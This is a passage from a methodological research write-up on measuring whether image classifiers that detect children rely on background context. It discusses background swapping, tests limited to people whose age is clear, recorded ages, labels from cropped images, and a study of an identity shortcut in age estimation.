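Simple edits may be good enough to test for reliance on context. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) describes a training method that cuts objects out of pictures, fills the holes they leave, and puts the objects on other backgrounds. Filling the holes with a generative program worked best, but only by about two percentage points in accuracy on the worst-performing group and one point overall. Filling them with the picture's average colour worked almost as well.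 These results are about training, so they only indirectly support using simple edits in a test.

Removing context can also remove useful information about the person, which Hirota and colleagues call *overadjustment*. Furniture, for example, helps a viewer judge how tall someone is, so blurring it may make a child's age harder to estimate even for a classifier that does not associate furniture with children.

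A background test also covers only the contexts that the tester thinks to change. *SPELUNKA* instead searches for associations that nobody has specified in advance, since researchers don't know which ones a model has learned.

### People whose age is clear

Testers can also avoid doubtful labels by using only people who are clearly children or clearly adults. A seven-year-old is labeled "child" whether the label comes from a birth record, from observers who see the whole picture or from observers who see only the person. Context is unlikely to change any of these labels, so a tester can measure the shortcut gap on clear children and the corresponding gap in false positive rates on clear adults.

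The result may not hold near 18, because context matters most when the person's appearance gives little indication of whether they are a child. Suppose a classifier adds evidence from the person and the context as log-odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability that the image shows a child. Child-typical contexts add 1 and adult-typical contexts subtract 1. The classifier flags an image if *p* is above 50%.

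| Person | Evidence from the person | *p*, child-typical context | *p*, adult-typical context | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly a child | +4 | 99% | 95% | In both |
| Borderline | +0.5 | 82% | 38% | In child-typical only |
| Clearly an adult | −4 | 5% | 1% | In neither |

The classifier gives context the same weight in every row. A test on clear cases would show no gap, while a test on children like the one in the second row would show a gap of 100 points. Comparing the probabilities would help a little, since they differ by four points even for the clear cases.

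*Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) tested the age classifier FairFace on three collections of faces and found that most of its mistakes put a person in the age group next to the correct one, such as 40–59 instead of 20–39. Errors were therefore concentrated near the boundaries between groups. Leaving everyone near 18 out of a test would remove most of the cases in which context could change a classifier's answer.

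Finding a gap among clear cases is more informative than finding none, although context may not be the only cause. Children in offices or at concerts may be smaller in the picture or partly hidden behind adults, in which case even a classifier that ignores the background would miss more of them. Changing the background avoids this problem because it keeps the same person at the same size, so the two designs complement each other.

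### Birth dates

Recorded ages don't depend on what annotators saw, so the context in an image cannot bias them. If the records are correct, a tester can directly measure how much a classifier relies on context when it assesses 15- to 17-year-olds.

Few existing photograph collections are suitable for measuring reliance on context. NIST's portraits have exact ages but plain backgrounds, and web photographs have varied backgrounds but unreliable dates. The tester would have to collect ordinary photographs from people who can supply their date of birth and the date of each picture. If the true positive rate is about 90%, measuring the difference in that rate between two kinds of context to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires about 770 children in each.

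FG-Net, a collection of 1,002 pictures of 82 people at different ages, is far too small for such a test. Pictures of the same person are also not independent of each other.

*When a Zero-Shooter Cheats* (2026) shows how recorded ages and label-free tests can be combined to study a different shortcut. Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise a celebrity and estimate age from information learned about that person instead of from the picture. They call this the *identity shortcut*. They list context, along with the face and posture, among the features that people assume age estimators use, so they don't treat context as a shortcut.

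They first measured the effect without age labels, by comparing each model's estimates with those of MiVOLO, an age-estimation program whose training data probably included few celebrities. Estimates from Google's Gemini 3 Flash differed from MiVOLO's by an average of 4.48 years for celebrities the model recognised and 3.03 years for other people. The gap between these averages, 1.45 years, is the estimated effect of recognising someone. Across six models, the effect ranged from about zero to 1.45 years.

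They then used recorded ages to test whether the shortcut caused errors. In five models, they shifted the internal activity towards that seen for people the model didn't recognise. The average error fell in eight of ten comparisons, by 10.8% overall. It fell most for Gemma 3 on FG-Net, from 8.36 to 6.24 years. For Gemma 4 on a celebrity dataset, it rose from 6.50 to 6.73 years.

The same two steps could be applied to context. Researchers could change the backgrounds to measure how much a classifier responds to them, then use recorded ages to test whether weakening that response makes the classifier more accurate. Imgrund and colleagues averaged errors over all ages, but a study of child detection would have to report results near 18 separately.

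### Labels from crops

To measure apparent age from the person alone, a tester can ask annotators to judge a picture cropped to that person, as Garcia and colleagues did for web photographs. The classifier still sees the whole image. If it flags a larger share of the people labelled "child" when they appear in contexts typical of children, the difference cannot be due to annotators seeing the background.

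The method doesn't remove all context, because a rectangular crop usually includes clothing and part of the background, and sometimes another person. Annotators may also be worse at judging age from a crop, and wrong labels can produce a false gap even if the errors are unrelated to context, as the example with different shares of children showed.

Many people in images are also too small or too hidden for anyone to judge. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) compared gender labels taken from captions with labels from annotators who looked at each person. Among the 5,413 images with a caption label, the two labels agreed for 66.3% and disagreed for 1.4%. The remaining 32.3% had no reliable single label, for example because the person was too small or the picture showed both men and women.

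Age seems at least as hard to judge. MIAP's annotators answered "unknown" for the perceived age of 182,828 of 454,331 people, or 40%, according to the counts in *Data Cards*. They saw the whole image, so annotators who see only crops might answer "unknown" more often.

Leaving these people out may change the gap. Small and partly hidden figures are probably more common in crowds and street scenes than in family portraits, so the remaining images would represent some contexts better than others. A tester can at least report how many people in each context had no usable label.

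Cropping the classifier's input as well is another way to measure reliance. If its answers for the same people change when it sees only the crop, something outside the crop affected them. *Anny-Fit* (2026), a paper on reconstructing people's body shapes from photographs, compares ways of asking a model for a person's age group and gender. Showing the model only the person's body and showing it only the head were among the most effective. The pictures contained several people, though, so cropping may have helped mainly by making clear which person the question was about.
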